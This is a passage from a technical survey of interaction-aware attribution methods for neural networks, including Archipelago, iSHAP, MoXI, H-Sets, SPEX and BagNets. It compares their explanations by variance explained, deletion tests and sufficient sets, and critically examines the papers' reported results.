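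Kang and colleagues interpret the synergy between dog and ball as evidence that the model understands that the dog is playing with the ball. The logarithm supports their case because the log-probability of a sentence is the sum of the log-probabilities of its successive words. If "dog" depended only on the dog patches and "basketball" only on the ball patches, the two effects would add up and there would be no synergy. So some part of the description must depend on both objects. That part could be the phrase "playing with", as Kang and colleagues suggest, or it could be the word "basketball", if the ball is easier to identify with a dog beside it. Measuring the log-probability of each word separately would show which words the synergy comes from.

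Interactions can also involve regions that are far apart. HotpotQA is a data set whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles. For one question, the context had 128 sentences, and human annotators had marked three as necessary for the answer. These three formed the strongest three-way interaction that SPEX found, out of 341,376 possible triples. Scoring each sentence separately could have ranked the same three at the top, but it would not have shown that the model combined them.

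## The case for explaining by groups of regions

If "never" and "fails" affect the model's output as a phrase, an explanation can treat them as one region. Masking both words in the kettle sentence lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.5, so "never fails" gets +0.4. The two words are now always masked together, so the explanation needs no interaction term for them.

This works for any number of regions if the output is a constant plus one function per group, with no region in two groups. Each group's score is then the rise in output when we reveal that group alone. The scores add up exactly to the rise from revealing every region, and there are never more scores than regions. Groups can also show what scores for single regions miss. In the earlier example of two models that match the words "dog" and "ball" to patches, grouping each word with its partner patch is enough to expose the model that confuses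 the objects, but finding the groups is difficult.

### Merging regions that interact

In *How does This Interaction Affect Me?* (2020), Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu argue that explanations should report an interaction's effect on the output, which is different from its strength. Their example is the review "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie". The negative words are partly redundant, so the Shapley–Taylor index gives "bad" and "awful" a positive interaction, although together they make the review more negative. The paper's method, Archipelago, uses interactions only to decide which regions to group, and then scores the groups.

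To test a pair, Archipelago calculates its second difference twice, once with all other regions visible and once with all of them masked, and averages the two squares. Squaring prevents opposite signs from cancelling, so each pair in the majority function of three regions gets a strength of 1, although its Shapley interaction index is 0. The method then merges pairs that share a region. If region 1 interacts with 2, and 2 with 3, all three form one group. The score of a group $I$ is

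$$\phi(I) = f(I) - f(\varnothing),$$

where $f(I)$ is the output with only the regions in $I$ visible.

This test can miss an interaction that occurs only when some of the other regions are visible and others are masked. Tsang and colleagues assume that such cases are unlikely, because a blank patch or placeholder word should have no special meaning when combined with real patches or words. They also keep only the few strongest pairs, so that the groups stay small. This leaves some interactions between groups, so the scores may not add up exactly.

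The main experiment compared the scores with human labels. For a BERT sentiment classifier, Archipelago's phrase scores had a correlation of 0.84 with people's ratings of the phrases, against 0.79 for the next-best method. For the image network ResNet152, the experiment tested how well the scores separated segments showing the predicted object from other segments. Archipelago reached an AUC of 0.92, where 0.5 is chance, and Integrated Gradients came second with 0.79. Both results cover the highest and lowest tenth of scores, though Tsang and colleagues report similar performance on the rest. The experiment measures agreement with people, which was their aim, but it is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a correct explanation would do badly on this test if the classifier recognised boats by the water around them.

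Archipelago needs a cut-off for which pairs to merge. Xu, Cüppers and Vreeken (2024), in *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations*, treat the choice of groups as an optimisation problem instead. Let $v(S)$ be the change in output when only the regions in $S$ are visible. Their method, iSHAP, looks for the partition $\Pi$ of the regions that minimises

$$\Bigl(v(N) - \sum_{S \in \Pi} v(S)\Bigr)^2 + \lambda \sum_{S \in \Pi} \frac{|S|(|S|-1)}{2},$$

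where $N$ is the set of all regions. The first part is the squared error from adding up the groups, and the second charges $\lambda$ for every pair of regions that share a group. In the kettle sentence, $v$ is −0.1 for "never", −0.4 for "fails" and +0.4 for both. Keeping the words apart costs $(0.4 + 0.5)^2 = 0.81$ and merging them costs $\lambda$, so the method merges them if $\lambda$ is below 0.81.

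Even ten regions can be partitioned in 115,975 ways, so iSHAP narrows the search. It samples each pair's second difference under many masks and uses a t-test to check whether the average differs from zero. Significant pairs become the edges of a graph, and two regions can share a group only if a path connects them. An exact version tries every remaining partition, while a greedy version starts from single regions and repeatedly makes the merge that helps most. The final scores are Shapley values with the groups as players.

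Both stages can miss interactions. The t-test relies on an average, so it detects no interactions in the majority function when all masks are equally likely. The objective uses only the output for the intact input, where errors can cancel. For $x_1x_2 - x_3x_4$, each region alone has $v = 0$, and so does the full set. The objective therefore doesn't penalize leaving all four regions separate, even though the model consists of two interactions.

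Xu and colleagues tested how well the explanations predict a model's output on new data points, each made by mixing the features of two existing points. They used seven tabular data sets and five kinds of model. On a credit data set, iSHAP reached an $R^2$ of 0.9, compared with 0.6 to 0.7 for SHAP, LIME and n-Shapley values. iSHAP's explanations are also much shorter than those from n-Shapley values, which had 751 nonzero terms for a single prediction of bicycle rentals from ten features.

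Xu and colleagues' medical example is a random forest that predicts whether hospitalised Covid-19 patients will survive. For a 55-year-old with diabetes and hypertension, SHAP gives hypertension +7.1 percentage points, which makes it appear to improve the patient's chance of survival. iSHAP puts age, diabetes and hypertension in one group worth +28.8 points, of which 18.6 come from interaction. They explain that diabetes and hypertension generally lower the predicted survival, but much less for a patient who is younger than most in the data.

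### Growing a set from one region

Instead of dividing up the whole input, one can build a single set of regions that together have a large effect. This is the approach of Sumiyasu, Kawamoto and Kera, in *Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions* (2024). Their method, MoXI, starts from a fully masked image and keeps revealing the patch that raises the output most. When the patches in $S$ are already visible, the gain from patch $b$ is

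$$f(S \cup b) - f(S) = \bigl[f(b) - f(\varnothing)\bigr] + \bigl[f(S \cup b) - f(S) - f(b) + f(\varnothing)\bigr].$$

The first bracket is the effect of $b$ alone, and the second is its interaction with $S$, treated as a single unit. A patch that repeats what $S$ already shows has a large negative interaction, so the method skips it. Sumiyasu and colleagues concede that the algorithm seems trivial in hindsight, since it doesn't need to calculate the two brackets separately.

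The MoXI paper illustrates redundancy with a model that adds up the digits in a picture, counting repeated digits once. If the picture shows 8, 8, 5 and 1, the correct answer is 14. Each 8 has a Shapley value of 4, so a Shapley ranking reveals the 5 and both 8s before the 1, and the sum after three digits is only 13. MoXI reveals one 8, the 5 and the 1, which gives 14.

A small vision transformer was shown only 4% of each image (about 8 of 196 patches) from 1,000 ImageNet photographs it had originally classified correctly. Its accuracy was 90% when MoXI chose the patches and 25% when Shapley values did. It was 4% with attention rollout, which traces the network's attention weights, and 2% with Grad-CAM, which weights the network's internal feature maps by gradients. The comparison favours MoXI, however, because each of its steps maximises almost exactly what the test measures. Sumiyasu and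 colleagues also estimated the Shapley values from only 200 samples.

MoXI has a second version, which starts from the intact image and repeatedly masks the patch whose removal lowers the output most. When it had masked 10% of each image, accuracy fell to 16%, compared with about 79% for Grad-CAM and attention rollout. The two versions can select different patches. In the paper's examples, the patches selected by insertion include background, such as the sea around a duck, while those selected by deletion mostly cover the object. We would expect this when regions interact. If either of two regions is enough to produce the label (an OR), revealing one produces it, but both must be masked to remove it. If both regions are needed (an AND), both must be revealed to produce the label, but masking one removes it. "The most important group" is therefore ambiguous unless we specify whether the group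 should produce the label when revealed or remove it when masked.

*H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues, 2026) works with individual pixels instead of patches. It first divides the image into segments with Segment Anything, a general segmentation model. In each segment, it takes the pixel with the highest Integrated Gradients score as a seed. It then calculates the second derivatives of the class score with respect to the seed and each other pixel, which form one row of the Hessian matrix. Pixels whose second derivative exceeds 0.5 join the set, the strongest of them become new seeds, and the process repeats until the set has 2,000 features (3,000 for a data set of bird photographs). An explanation consists of five such sets.

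Like Integrated Hessians, H-Sets needs smooth units in place of ReLU units. The segments make visually coherent sets more likely, but they don't confine the explanation to the object. When Mehrotra and colleagues trained a digit classifier on images with a decoy patch that revealed the label, H-Sets highlighted the patch. The published threshold applies to the signed second derivative, not its absolute value, so a pair with a strongly negative second derivative never qualifies.

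To score a set, H-Sets moves along a straight line from a baseline image to the real one. At each step it measures how fast the output changes in the direction of the set's pixels and takes the absolute value. It averages these values along the line, repeats the calculation for random subsets, and adds up the results. Mehrotra and colleagues present this as measuring interaction through Harsanyi dividends, but the score can be positive even when the features don't interact. For $x_1 + x_2$, with both features rising from 0 to 1, the rate for the pair is $\sqrt2$, but its Harsanyi dividend is 0. The score also isn't linear, although the paper claims it is, because taking the absolute value leaves every score unchanged when the sign of the model's output is reversed. So interactions help choose the sets, but the scores measure how sensitive the output is to each set's pixels.

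The main evidence comes from ROAD, a deletion test that fills in the removed pixels from their surroundings so that they don't leave obvious holes. The score is the average drop in the output for the predicted class, so higher is better. The table shows averages over 1,000 correctly classified images.

| Images and network | H-Sets | MoXI | Archipelago | Integrated Gradients | DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
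| ImageNet, VGG16 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| ImageNet, ResNet101 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet121 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| ImageNet, MobileNetV3 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.35 |
| Birds, VGG16 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Birds, ResNet101 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| Birds, DenseNet121 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
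| Birds, MobileNetV3 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.45 |

H-Sets has the highest score in all eight rows of the paper's main comparison. DeepLIFT, an additive method that traces differences in activation back to the pixels, appears only in the appendix, where it clearly beats H-Sets on two ImageNet networks. On the bird photographs, Integrated Gradients comes within 0.05 of H-Sets and beats Archipelago on every network. The results therefore don't show that methods that include interactions rank pixels better in general.

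It is also unclear how much the Hessian contributes. H-Sets scored lower on all eight rows with random seeds than with Integrated Gradients seeds, and on three of the four bird networks it scored below plain Integrated Gradients. When the interaction threshold was raised from 0.1 to 0.8 on one network, scores stayed between 0.37 and 0.41 with no trend. Mehrotra and colleagues take this as a sign of robustness, but it also means that requiring stronger interactions didn't improve the explanation. A useful control would fill sets of the same size with the highest-scoring Integrated Gradients pixels in each segment.

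A second faithfulness measure gives H-Sets little support. It correlates the scores of random groups of pixels with the change in output when those pixels are replaced. Mehrotra and colleagues write that H-Sets consistently outperforms the other methods on this measure, but in their own figures it does worse than at least one other method on DenseNet for both data sets. Most of the correlations are close to zero for every method.

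### Sufficient sets

Another kind of group explanation identifies a sufficient set of regions, without giving scores. A set is sufficient if keeping it fixed guarantees the prediction, whatever happens to the other regions. With a single baseline, this means the label stays the same under every mask that leaves the set visible. The full input is always sufficient, so only small sets are informative.

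A sufficient set of regions can be small in two senses. It is subset-minimal if removing any one region makes it insufficient, and cardinally minimal if no sufficient set has fewer regions. Suppose the model outputs "cat" when region 1 is visible or when regions 2 and 3 both are. The sets {1} and {2, 3} are both subset-minimal, but only {1} is cardinally minimal. The usual search starts from the full input and tries regions one at a time, dropping each if the remaining regions are still sufficient. If it tries region 1 first, it ends with {2, 3}, and if it tries region 1 last, it ends with {1}.

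A single heatmap can't show these alternatives. In this example the Shapley values are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, which makes regions 2 and 3 look minor, although together they produce the label without region 1. The majority function and the AND of three regions both give every region a Shapley value of 1/3. A list of sufficient sets distinguishes the two models, because any two regions are sufficient for the majority function but the AND requires all three. Structured Attention Graphs, which Vivswan Shitole and colleagues proposed in 2021, apply this idea to photographs by showing several combinations of patches in one graph.

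Sufficient sets handle redundancy well, and redundancy is where interaction terms are hardest to read. If any one of ten patches is enough for "cat", the explanation is ten sets of one patch each, instead of 1,023 Möbius coefficients. But the sets show only whether the label stays the same, not how much each region contributes or whether a region outside the set raises or lowers the output. For models that predict a number, one also has to choose how much change in the output to allow.

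### Models with limited interactions

One can also avoid the search for interactions by building a model that allows only a few. The designer chooses a list $\mathcal{L}$ of feature sets, and the model's output is a constant plus one function for each set on the list:

$$F(x) = c + \sum_{S \in \mathcal{L}} g_S(x_S).$$

The function $g_S$ uses only the features in $S$. If every set has one feature, the model is additive. Neural additive models, introduced in 2021, are additive models that use a small neural network for each feature. Adding pairs of features allows interactions of order two, and one can plot each pair's function as a surface. The terms are part of the model, so recovering them requires no estimate or interaction index.

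In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) study such models with terms of any order and look for the smallest sufficient sets of features. Their guarantee covers all changes to the remaining features within a fixed distance of the input. Finding the smallest set is intractable in the worst case, even when the order of the terms is limited, so they use two workarounds.

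A stricter definition allows terms that share a feature to use different values for it. Suppose two terms share $x_2$. Depending on the value of $x_2$, one contributes −2 or 3, and the other correspondingly contributes 3 or −2. The real total is 1 either way, so $x_2$ doesn't affect it. But if the terms could use different values, the total could be −4, so the stricter definition requires $x_2$ in the set. The resulting sets are always sufficient but can be larger than necessary.

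The other workaround limits which features can interact. Refaeli and colleagues merge terms that share a feature, much as Archipelago merges pairs, and keep each merged group small. The groups then share no features, and the method finds the smallest sufficient sets under the ordinary definition. The table compares both kinds of order-two model with additive ones on three tabular data sets. Each cell gives test accuracy, followed by the average number of features in the sufficient set.

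| Data set (features) | Additive | All pairs, stricter definition | Limited pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing (8) | 0.8619; 1.22 | 0.8886; 1.57 | 0.8777; 1.26 |
| COMPAS (13) | 0.6648; 3.69 | 0.6742; 6.58 | 0.6799; 2.56 |
| Heart Disease (13) | 0.8525; 2.85 | 0.8525; 3.79 | 0.8525; 2.46 |

Including interactions raised accuracy here by 0 to 2.7 percentage points, although the abstract describes models with interactions as much more accurate. Limiting the pairs lowered accuracy by about one point on California Housing and did not lower it on the other two data sets. On a bicycle-rental data set, raising the order from two to four increased accuracy slightly, from 0.916 to 0.930.

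Across the nine data sets in the study, the smallest sufficient sets of the limited models averaged between 2% and 31% of the features. Dropping features one at a time left larger sets on every data set. On a credit data set with 22 features, for example, those sets averaged 55% of the features, compared with 21% for the smallest sets. Long running times suggest that many of the one-at-a-time searches hit a time limit before finishing, which would have made their sets larger.

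### Hidden structure and overlapping interactions

Merging regions into a group leaves out how they interact. AND, OR and the average of two regions all become one group with a score of 1. In the photograph of a dog with a basketball, Kang and colleagues found redundancy among the parts of the dog and synergy between the dog and the ball. A method that merged all these patches would report one group and show neither the redundancy nor the synergy. Similarly, in the Covid-19 example, the group's score doesn't show whether hypertension helps or harms this patient.

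Defenders can reply that an explanation can include more than the groups. Xu and colleagues split each group's score into the regions' separate effects and their interaction, and also provide the graph of significant pairs. Tsang and colleagues propose a slider that changes how many pairs Archipelago merges. In a review that calls a film predictable but stylish, "predictable" is negative at first and becomes positive once it is merged with the words of praise. These additions help, but they do so by restoring some of the interaction terms that the groups replaced.

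Overlapping interactions are a harder problem for partitions. In $x_1x_2 + x_2x_3$, region 2 interacts with both of the others, but regions 1 and 3 don't interact. Archipelago merges all three. iSHAP minimizes an objective that is 4 for three separate regions, $1 + \lambda$ for one of the interacting pairs and a single region, and $3\lambda$ for one group of three. For $\lambda$ between 1/2 and 3, the best partition contains one of the two pairs, but {1, 2} and {2, 3} tie, so the explanation shows one interaction and omits an equally strong one. The problem can be worse in larger models. In the simplified version of CLIP, any word may interact with any patch, so a partition that keeps all interacting regions together could put the entire input into one group.

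A threshold or a penalty can break the chain by removing weak interactions. This works when a few interactions dominate, but not when the overlapping ones are equally strong, as in $x_1x_2 + x_2x_3$. Xu and colleagues plan to allow several interactions per feature in future work. Sufficient sets avoid the problem because they can overlap, as the three pairs do for the majority function.

A different objection to models with limited interactions is that they may lose accuracy. The results of Refaeli and colleagues suggest that a few small groups of features are enough for some tabular data, but the table compares only additive models and their extensions, so it doesn't show how much accuracy an unrestricted network would add. The data sets have 8 to 30 features and include no images or text. For an image with 121 patches, a model with all pairs would need thousands of pair terms, and its explanations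 would be complete only because the model could not use three patches jointly. Building such a model also doesn't help someone who has to explain a network that is already in use.

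## How much of a model's behaviour depends on interactions

If interactions account for 2% of the variance in a model's output, one additive score per region loses very little, and explanations that include interactions are hardly needed. If they account for half, an additive heatmap leaves out a large part of what the model does. Deletion tests can't show how large the interactions are because they only compare rankings, and the gap found between first-order and total-order indices may be due to sampling noise. A more direct test is to mask regions at random, predict each output from the explanation, and compare the predictions with the model's outputs.

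### Variance by order

Kang and colleagues ran this test for SPEX on three text tasks. For each input they drew 10,000 random masks, with every region visible half the time, and calculated

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_x \bigl(\hat f(x)-f(x)\bigr)^2}{\sum_x \bigl(f(x)-\bar f\bigr)^2},$$

where $\hat f$ is the explanation's prediction and $\bar f$ is the average output. Perfect predictions score 1, and always predicting the average scores 0.

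For comparison, they fitted an additive function by least squares to masks of the same kind. With enough data, the $R^2$ of this fit equals the sum of the first-order indices, and the rest of the variance comes from interactions. Faith-Banzhaf, a relative of Faith-Shap, extends the fit to pairs, triples and larger sets. Its $R^2$ approaches the share of variance due to all effects up to the chosen order.

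Nearly all of the additive fit's shortfall is due to interactions rather than too little data. The fit used about 43,000 training masks for reviews of up to 2,000 words. Fitting $n$ coefficients to $N$ masks lowers accuracy by roughly $(1-R^2)\,n/N$, which is below 0.02 here.

The first task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative using DistilBERT, a small language model. The regions were words, and the output was the logit of the positive class. The other two tasks, HotpotQA and DROP, used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The regions were sentences for HotpotQA and words for DROP, whose questions require counting, adding or sorting facts from a passage. In both tasks, the output measured how probable the model's original answer remained, on a logarithmic scale.

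| Task and input length | Additive | Up to pairs | Up to triples | Up to order four | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reviews, 16–31 words | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.98 | – | 0.97 |
| Reviews, 32–63 words | 0.68 | 0.90 | – | – | 0.93 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | – | – | – | 0.71 |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.29 | 0.53 | – | – | 0.58 |
| DROP, 128–255 words | 0.43 | – | – | – | 0.67 |
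| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 0.48 | – | – | – | 0.55 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| HotpotQA, 16–31 sentences | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.72 | – | 0.67 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | – | – | – | 0.63 |

A dash means that the fit would have needed too many terms.

In the shortest reviews, main effects account for 84% of the variance and pairs for another 12%. For HotpotQA inputs of 8 to 15 sentences, main effects account for 38%, pairs for 25%, triples for 14% and sets of four for 7%. The mean dimension (the average order of the effects) is about 1.2 for the reviews. For HotpotQA it is about 2.4 if the remaining 16% comes from interactions of order five.

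The additive fit on HotpotQA is about as good as the task would suggest. Annotators marked at most three sentences per question as necessary, and an additive fit to an AND of three regions has an $R^2$ of 0.43. Adding pairwise interactions would raise the $R^2$ for a three-way AND to 0.86, but in the experiment it reached only 0.63, so the model combines sentences in a more complicated way than a three-way AND.

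The abstract of the SPEX paper reports a gain of up to 20% over additive methods on long inputs, but the detailed results are more varied. For inputs with at least 64 regions, SPEX's $R^2$ was 0.04 to 0.24 higher, with both extremes on DROP. On the shortest HotpotQA contexts, it was 0.49 higher. These gains understate how much interactions matter, because SPEX does not find all of them. In the longest reviews, for example, interactions account for about 41% of the variance, but SPEX improves on the additive fit by only 12 percentage points.

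A model that works entirely by interaction can also have a high additive $R^2$. In the simplified version of CLIP, every word is multiplied by every patch. If all the products have equal weight and all masks are equally likely, interactions account for only $1/(W+P+1)$ of the variance, where $W$ is the number of words and $P$ the number of patches. For 20 words and 48 patches, this is 1.4%. The share is small because about half of the patches are visible under almost any mask, so revealing a word has nearly the same effect each time. The additive fit predicts typical masks very well but fails badly when all the patches are hidden. If each word is instead multiplied by just one patch of its own, interactions account for a third of the variance.

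### Why SHAP scores below zero

SHAP did much worse than the additive fit in the same experiment, although both give one score per region. Its average $R^2$ was 0.62 on the shortest reviews and −17.31 on the longest. A negative $R^2$ means that always predicting the average output would have been more accurate.

Kang and colleagues point out that Shapley values are meant to add up to the output for the intact input, not to predict the outputs for masked inputs. For an AND of $k$ regions, each Shapley value is $1/k$, so SHAP predicts an output of 1/2 when half the regions are visible, but the actual output is 0.

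| Regions in the AND | $R^2$ of the best additive fit | $R^2$ of the Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.43 | −0.90 |
| 10 | 0.01 | −280 |

Long inputs can produce large negative $R^2$ values even when interactions are weak. Suppose $n$ words contribute about equally to a total rise of 1 in the output. The outputs under random masks then have a variance of about $1/(4n)$, because the number of visible words stays close to $n/2$. SHAP's predictions average 1/2. If slight curvature makes the true average 0.55, the squared error from this offset is 0.0025, which is $0.01n$ times the variance. For 1,500 words, the offset alone lowers $R^2$ by 15. Adding 0.05 to every prediction would remove the offset without changing any word's score.

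SHAP's negative values are therefore weak evidence of how much a model depends on interactions. Comparing an interaction method with SHAP alone would greatly exaggerate the benefit of interactions, and the least-squares fit is the fairer baseline.

### A few hundred interactions, mostly nested

Interactions would be of little use in an explanation if millions of them were important. For the longest reviews, SPEX used an average of 82 Fourier coefficients, far fewer than the number of words, and still predicted the outputs better than an additive fit with one coefficient per word. But its $R^2$ was 0.71, so it may have missed many smaller interactions. For the shortest reviews it used 370 coefficients, which is too many for a useful summary, since a ten-word review has only 1,024 in total.

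*ProxySPEX* (Landon Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) extended the tests to a task with both images and text. (Landon Butler also worked on SPEX, and is not the Butler of *Higher-Order Feature Attribution*.) Their method fits an ensemble of decision trees to the model's outputs on masked inputs, then computes the Fourier coefficients from the trees. They compared it with LASSO, a linear fit that sets small coefficients to zero, on long inputs from the same three text tasks. They also used 50 captioned photographs from COCO, dividing each photograph into 48 patches and treating the words of the caption as further regions. For the photographs, the model was CLIP and the output was its loss in matching pictures to captions.

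ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more faithful than LASSO on average. The percentage alone doesn't show how much the linear fit misses, because a 20% gain could mean a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 or from 0.8 to 0.96. In the SPEX results for the same text tasks, additive fits at similar lengths had an $R^2$ of 0.62 on reviews, 0.44 on DROP and 0.53 on HotpotQA. These values may not apply exactly to ProxySPEX, because its paper is inconsistent about the model used for the two question-answering tasks. The main text names Llama models with 8 billion parameters, but the appendix names the 3-billion-parameter model used for SPEX.

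The shape of the curves is more informative than the percentages. As the number of training masks increased, LASSO levelled off while ProxySPEX continued to improve. If LASSO had only lacked data, more masks would have helped it too. We expect a plateau when a method has learned the main effects and cannot represent anything else.

On reviews and captioned photographs, about 200 Fourier coefficients were enough to match the accuracy of the full set. But the count depends on the expansion. A single Fourier coefficient of order five can turn into 32 Möbius coefficients, so 200 Fourier terms may become thousands of Möbius terms.

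Butler and colleagues also found that when an interaction is large, its subsets usually are too. They took the sets of regions with the $k$ largest Fourier coefficients and removed one region at a time from each set. The direct subset rate is the fraction of the resulting smaller sets that are also in the top $k$, averaged over the original sets. For example, if the largest coefficients belong to the empty set, {1}, {2} and {1, 3}, the first three sets score 1 and {1, 3} scores 1/2, because {1} is on the list but {3} is not. The rate is then 7/8. On 20 inputs from the review and caption tasks, the rate stayed above 80% for every $k$ they tested.

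This rate may overstate the nesting. A single region always counts as nested if the empty set is on the list, as it will be whenever the average output is large. If seven in ten of the top terms are single regions and the rest are pairs with only one of their two members on the list, the rate is still 85%. Separate rates for pairs and triples would be more convincing. A stricter measure in the same paper, which requires every subset to be on the list, gave somewhat lower values as $k$ grew. All of these rates come from functions that SPEX had fitted with an $R^2$ above 0.9.

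In a nested model, a region with strong interactions usually has a noticeable main effect too, so an additive map will seldom miss it completely. Cases like XOR, where both regions score zero, would be rare. But the additive scores would still give the wrong size for joint effects.

### Finding the regions that matter

Besides predicting outputs under random masks, Butler and colleagues used each explanation to choose which regions to mask in the intact input for the largest change in output. The regions ProxySPEX chose changed the output over 20% more than those LASSO chose. This result is useful because it doesn't depend on masks that hide half of the input. But it does require a good estimate of the interactions. With the same number of model runs, SPEX beat LASSO only on film reviews.

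Kang and colleagues tested whether SPEX finds the sentences that human annotators marked as necessary for answering a HotpotQA question. For each of the ten strongest interactions, they calculated the fraction of its sentences that were marked, then averaged the ten fractions. SPEX scored higher than Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf of order three, whatever the number of training masks.

The test did not include an additive method, and the measure would have been unfair to one. If annotators marked three sentences, an additive explanation can score at most 3/10, because the other seven entries in its top ten must be unmarked sentences. An explanation with interactions can list the same three sentences in seven combinations and score at least 7/10. The result shows that SPEX finds relevant sentences more efficiently than other interaction methods, but it does not show that additive scores would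 have missed them.

### Sparse AND and OR interactions

Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University makes a stronger claim about sparsity. In their most recent paper, Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, argue that a small number of logical rules can describe how a network responds to every mask of an input. The rules form the function

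$$h(x) = \sum_S I_S^{\text{and}}\,[\text{all of } S \text{ visible}] + \sum_S I_S^{\text{or}}\,[\text{at least one of } S \text{ visible}],$$

where each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The AND terms work like Möbius coefficients. The OR terms make redundancy much easier to describe, and a single one covers the case of ten patches that are each enough for "cat".

The experiments covered image networks, a network for three-dimensional shapes, and language models with up to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5, Phi-4 and distilled DeepSeek-R1 families. Each test selected nine or ten regions of an input and ran the model with every combination of them masked. On average, 10 to 79 of about 2,000 possible interactions had a noticeable effect, depending on the model. The 100 strongest interactions predicted the model's outputs on the masked inputs with an $R^2$ of 0.997.

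That figure is less impressive than it looks because ten regions have only 1,024 masks, so 100 terms amount to about one for every ten outputs. The corresponding scatter plot also combines masks from different inputs. If the $R^2$ covers the combined points, part of it reflects differences between the inputs' average outputs, which are easy to reproduce. Results for ten selected words or patches also can't show how many interactions there are among all the words of a long text or all 121 patches of an image.

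The method also has some freedom to make the result sparse. There are twice as many possible effects as outputs, so many different combinations of AND and OR terms reproduce the same outputs. *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (Li and Zhang, 2023), an earlier paper by the group, mentions a way of choosing among them to get fewer large terms. It reports about 20 to 80 large terms, much like the later study. Choosing the shortest description is reasonable for an explanation, but the count then describes a decomposition chosen for its sparsity from many that fit the model's outputs equally well. The same paper acknowledged that no theory guaranteed that a set with a large effect was a meaningful concept.

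The group has also tried to prove that sparsity must emerge in well-trained networks under certain conditions (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2023, *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts*). The 2026 paper's two conditions are that the average output with exactly $k$ regions visible rises as $k$ increases, and that it rises smoothly, with a second difference of at most $C/n$, where $n$ is the number of regions and $C$ is some constant.

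These conditions rule out some of the clearest examples of interaction. In the kettle sentence, the average output is 0.5 with no word visible, 0.25 with one and 0.9 with both, so it falls before it rises. An AND of many regions breaks the smoothness condition, because its average output stays at 0 until the last region appears. Zhang and colleagues report that most of the inputs they tested satisfy both conditions, but users may most need to see the interactions in the inputs that don't.

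Averages also can't detect interactions that cancel. For example, the average output of $x_1x_2 - x_3x_4$ is 0 for every $k$. The bound on the number of interactions therefore includes a factor for cancellation, which was measured rather than derived. A smaller factor gives a weaker bound. The factor was above 0.1 for 97% of inputs to language models and 87% of inputs to image networks.

A further experiment suggests that low-order interactions are the most reliable. The researchers trained a second network on the test data and checked which of the original network's interactions it shared. Measured by effect size, the two networks shared more than 70% of the first-order terms but only 33% of the sixth-order ones. An explanation that stops at pairs or triples would therefore mainly leave out the terms least likely to hold on new data.

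### Classifying images from local patches

There is evidence that a model can classify images well with very limited interactions. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built networks called BagNets that process an image only through small windows. They calculate the evidence for each class in each window separately, then average it over the image, so windows that don't overlap cannot interact. For example, an image with five loose wheels would give such a model more evidence for "bicycle" than a photograph of a bicycle.

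The correct label was among the model's top five guesses for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs with windows of 33 by 33 pixels. Windows of 17 by 17 pixels gave 80.5%, which matches the accuracy of AlexNet, the network that made deep learning popular for images in 2012. So a large part of ImageNet classification doesn't require combining distant parts of a picture.

But a BagNet is not additive in the sense used by attribution methods, because it can combine the pixels inside each window in any way. On a 224-pixel image, the patches of an 11-by-11 grid are about 20 pixels wide, so a 33-pixel window covers parts of four to nine patches. Neighbouring patches can therefore interact strongly, and a pair of ear tufts or whiskers may fit into a single window.

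The success of BagNets also doesn't show that ordinary networks work this way. To test whether they do, Brendel and Bethge masked patches that were separated by at least their own width and together covered about a quarter of the image. They added up the drops in the class score from masking each patch alone, then measured the drop from masking them all at once. Without interactions, the two totals would be equal. For VGG-16, a network from 2014, they were strongly correlated across images when the patches were more than 30 pixels apart. The correlation was weaker in deeper and more accurate networks, which suggests more interaction over long distances.

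Correlation is a lenient test of additivity. If the joint drop were always half the sum of the separate drops, the patches would be highly redundant but the correlation would still be 1. The test also covers only images fairly close to the original, with three quarters still visible, and excludes neighbouring patches by design.

Another result gives more practical support to additive maps. The researchers masked the 100 small squares, about 13% of the image, that each method ranked highest, and measured how confident a network remained in its original label. Lower confidence means a better ranking. On ResNet-50, confidence fell to between 0.26 and 0.29 with BagNet maps, compared with 0.38 for DeepLIFT and 0.49 for Integrated Gradients. The BagNet maps came from different networks with no long-range interactions, yet they identified important regions better than methods that had access to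 ResNet-50. The same was true for two deeper networks, but on VGG-16, DeepLIFT beat one of the three BagNets.

### When second-order terms change a heatmap

Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation*, compared heatmaps based on the gradient of a model's loss with heatmaps that also account for the loss's curvature, using the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives). They proved that the two maps are nearly the same if the network has ReLU units, there are many classes and the predicted class has a probability close to 1.

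The reason lies in the last step of the network. A ReLU network's logits are locally linear in the pixels, so any curvature in the loss comes from converting logits into probabilities. If $p$ is the vector of class probabilities and the columns of $W$ are the gradients of the logits, the Hessian is

$$H = W\bigl(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\bigr)W^\top.$$

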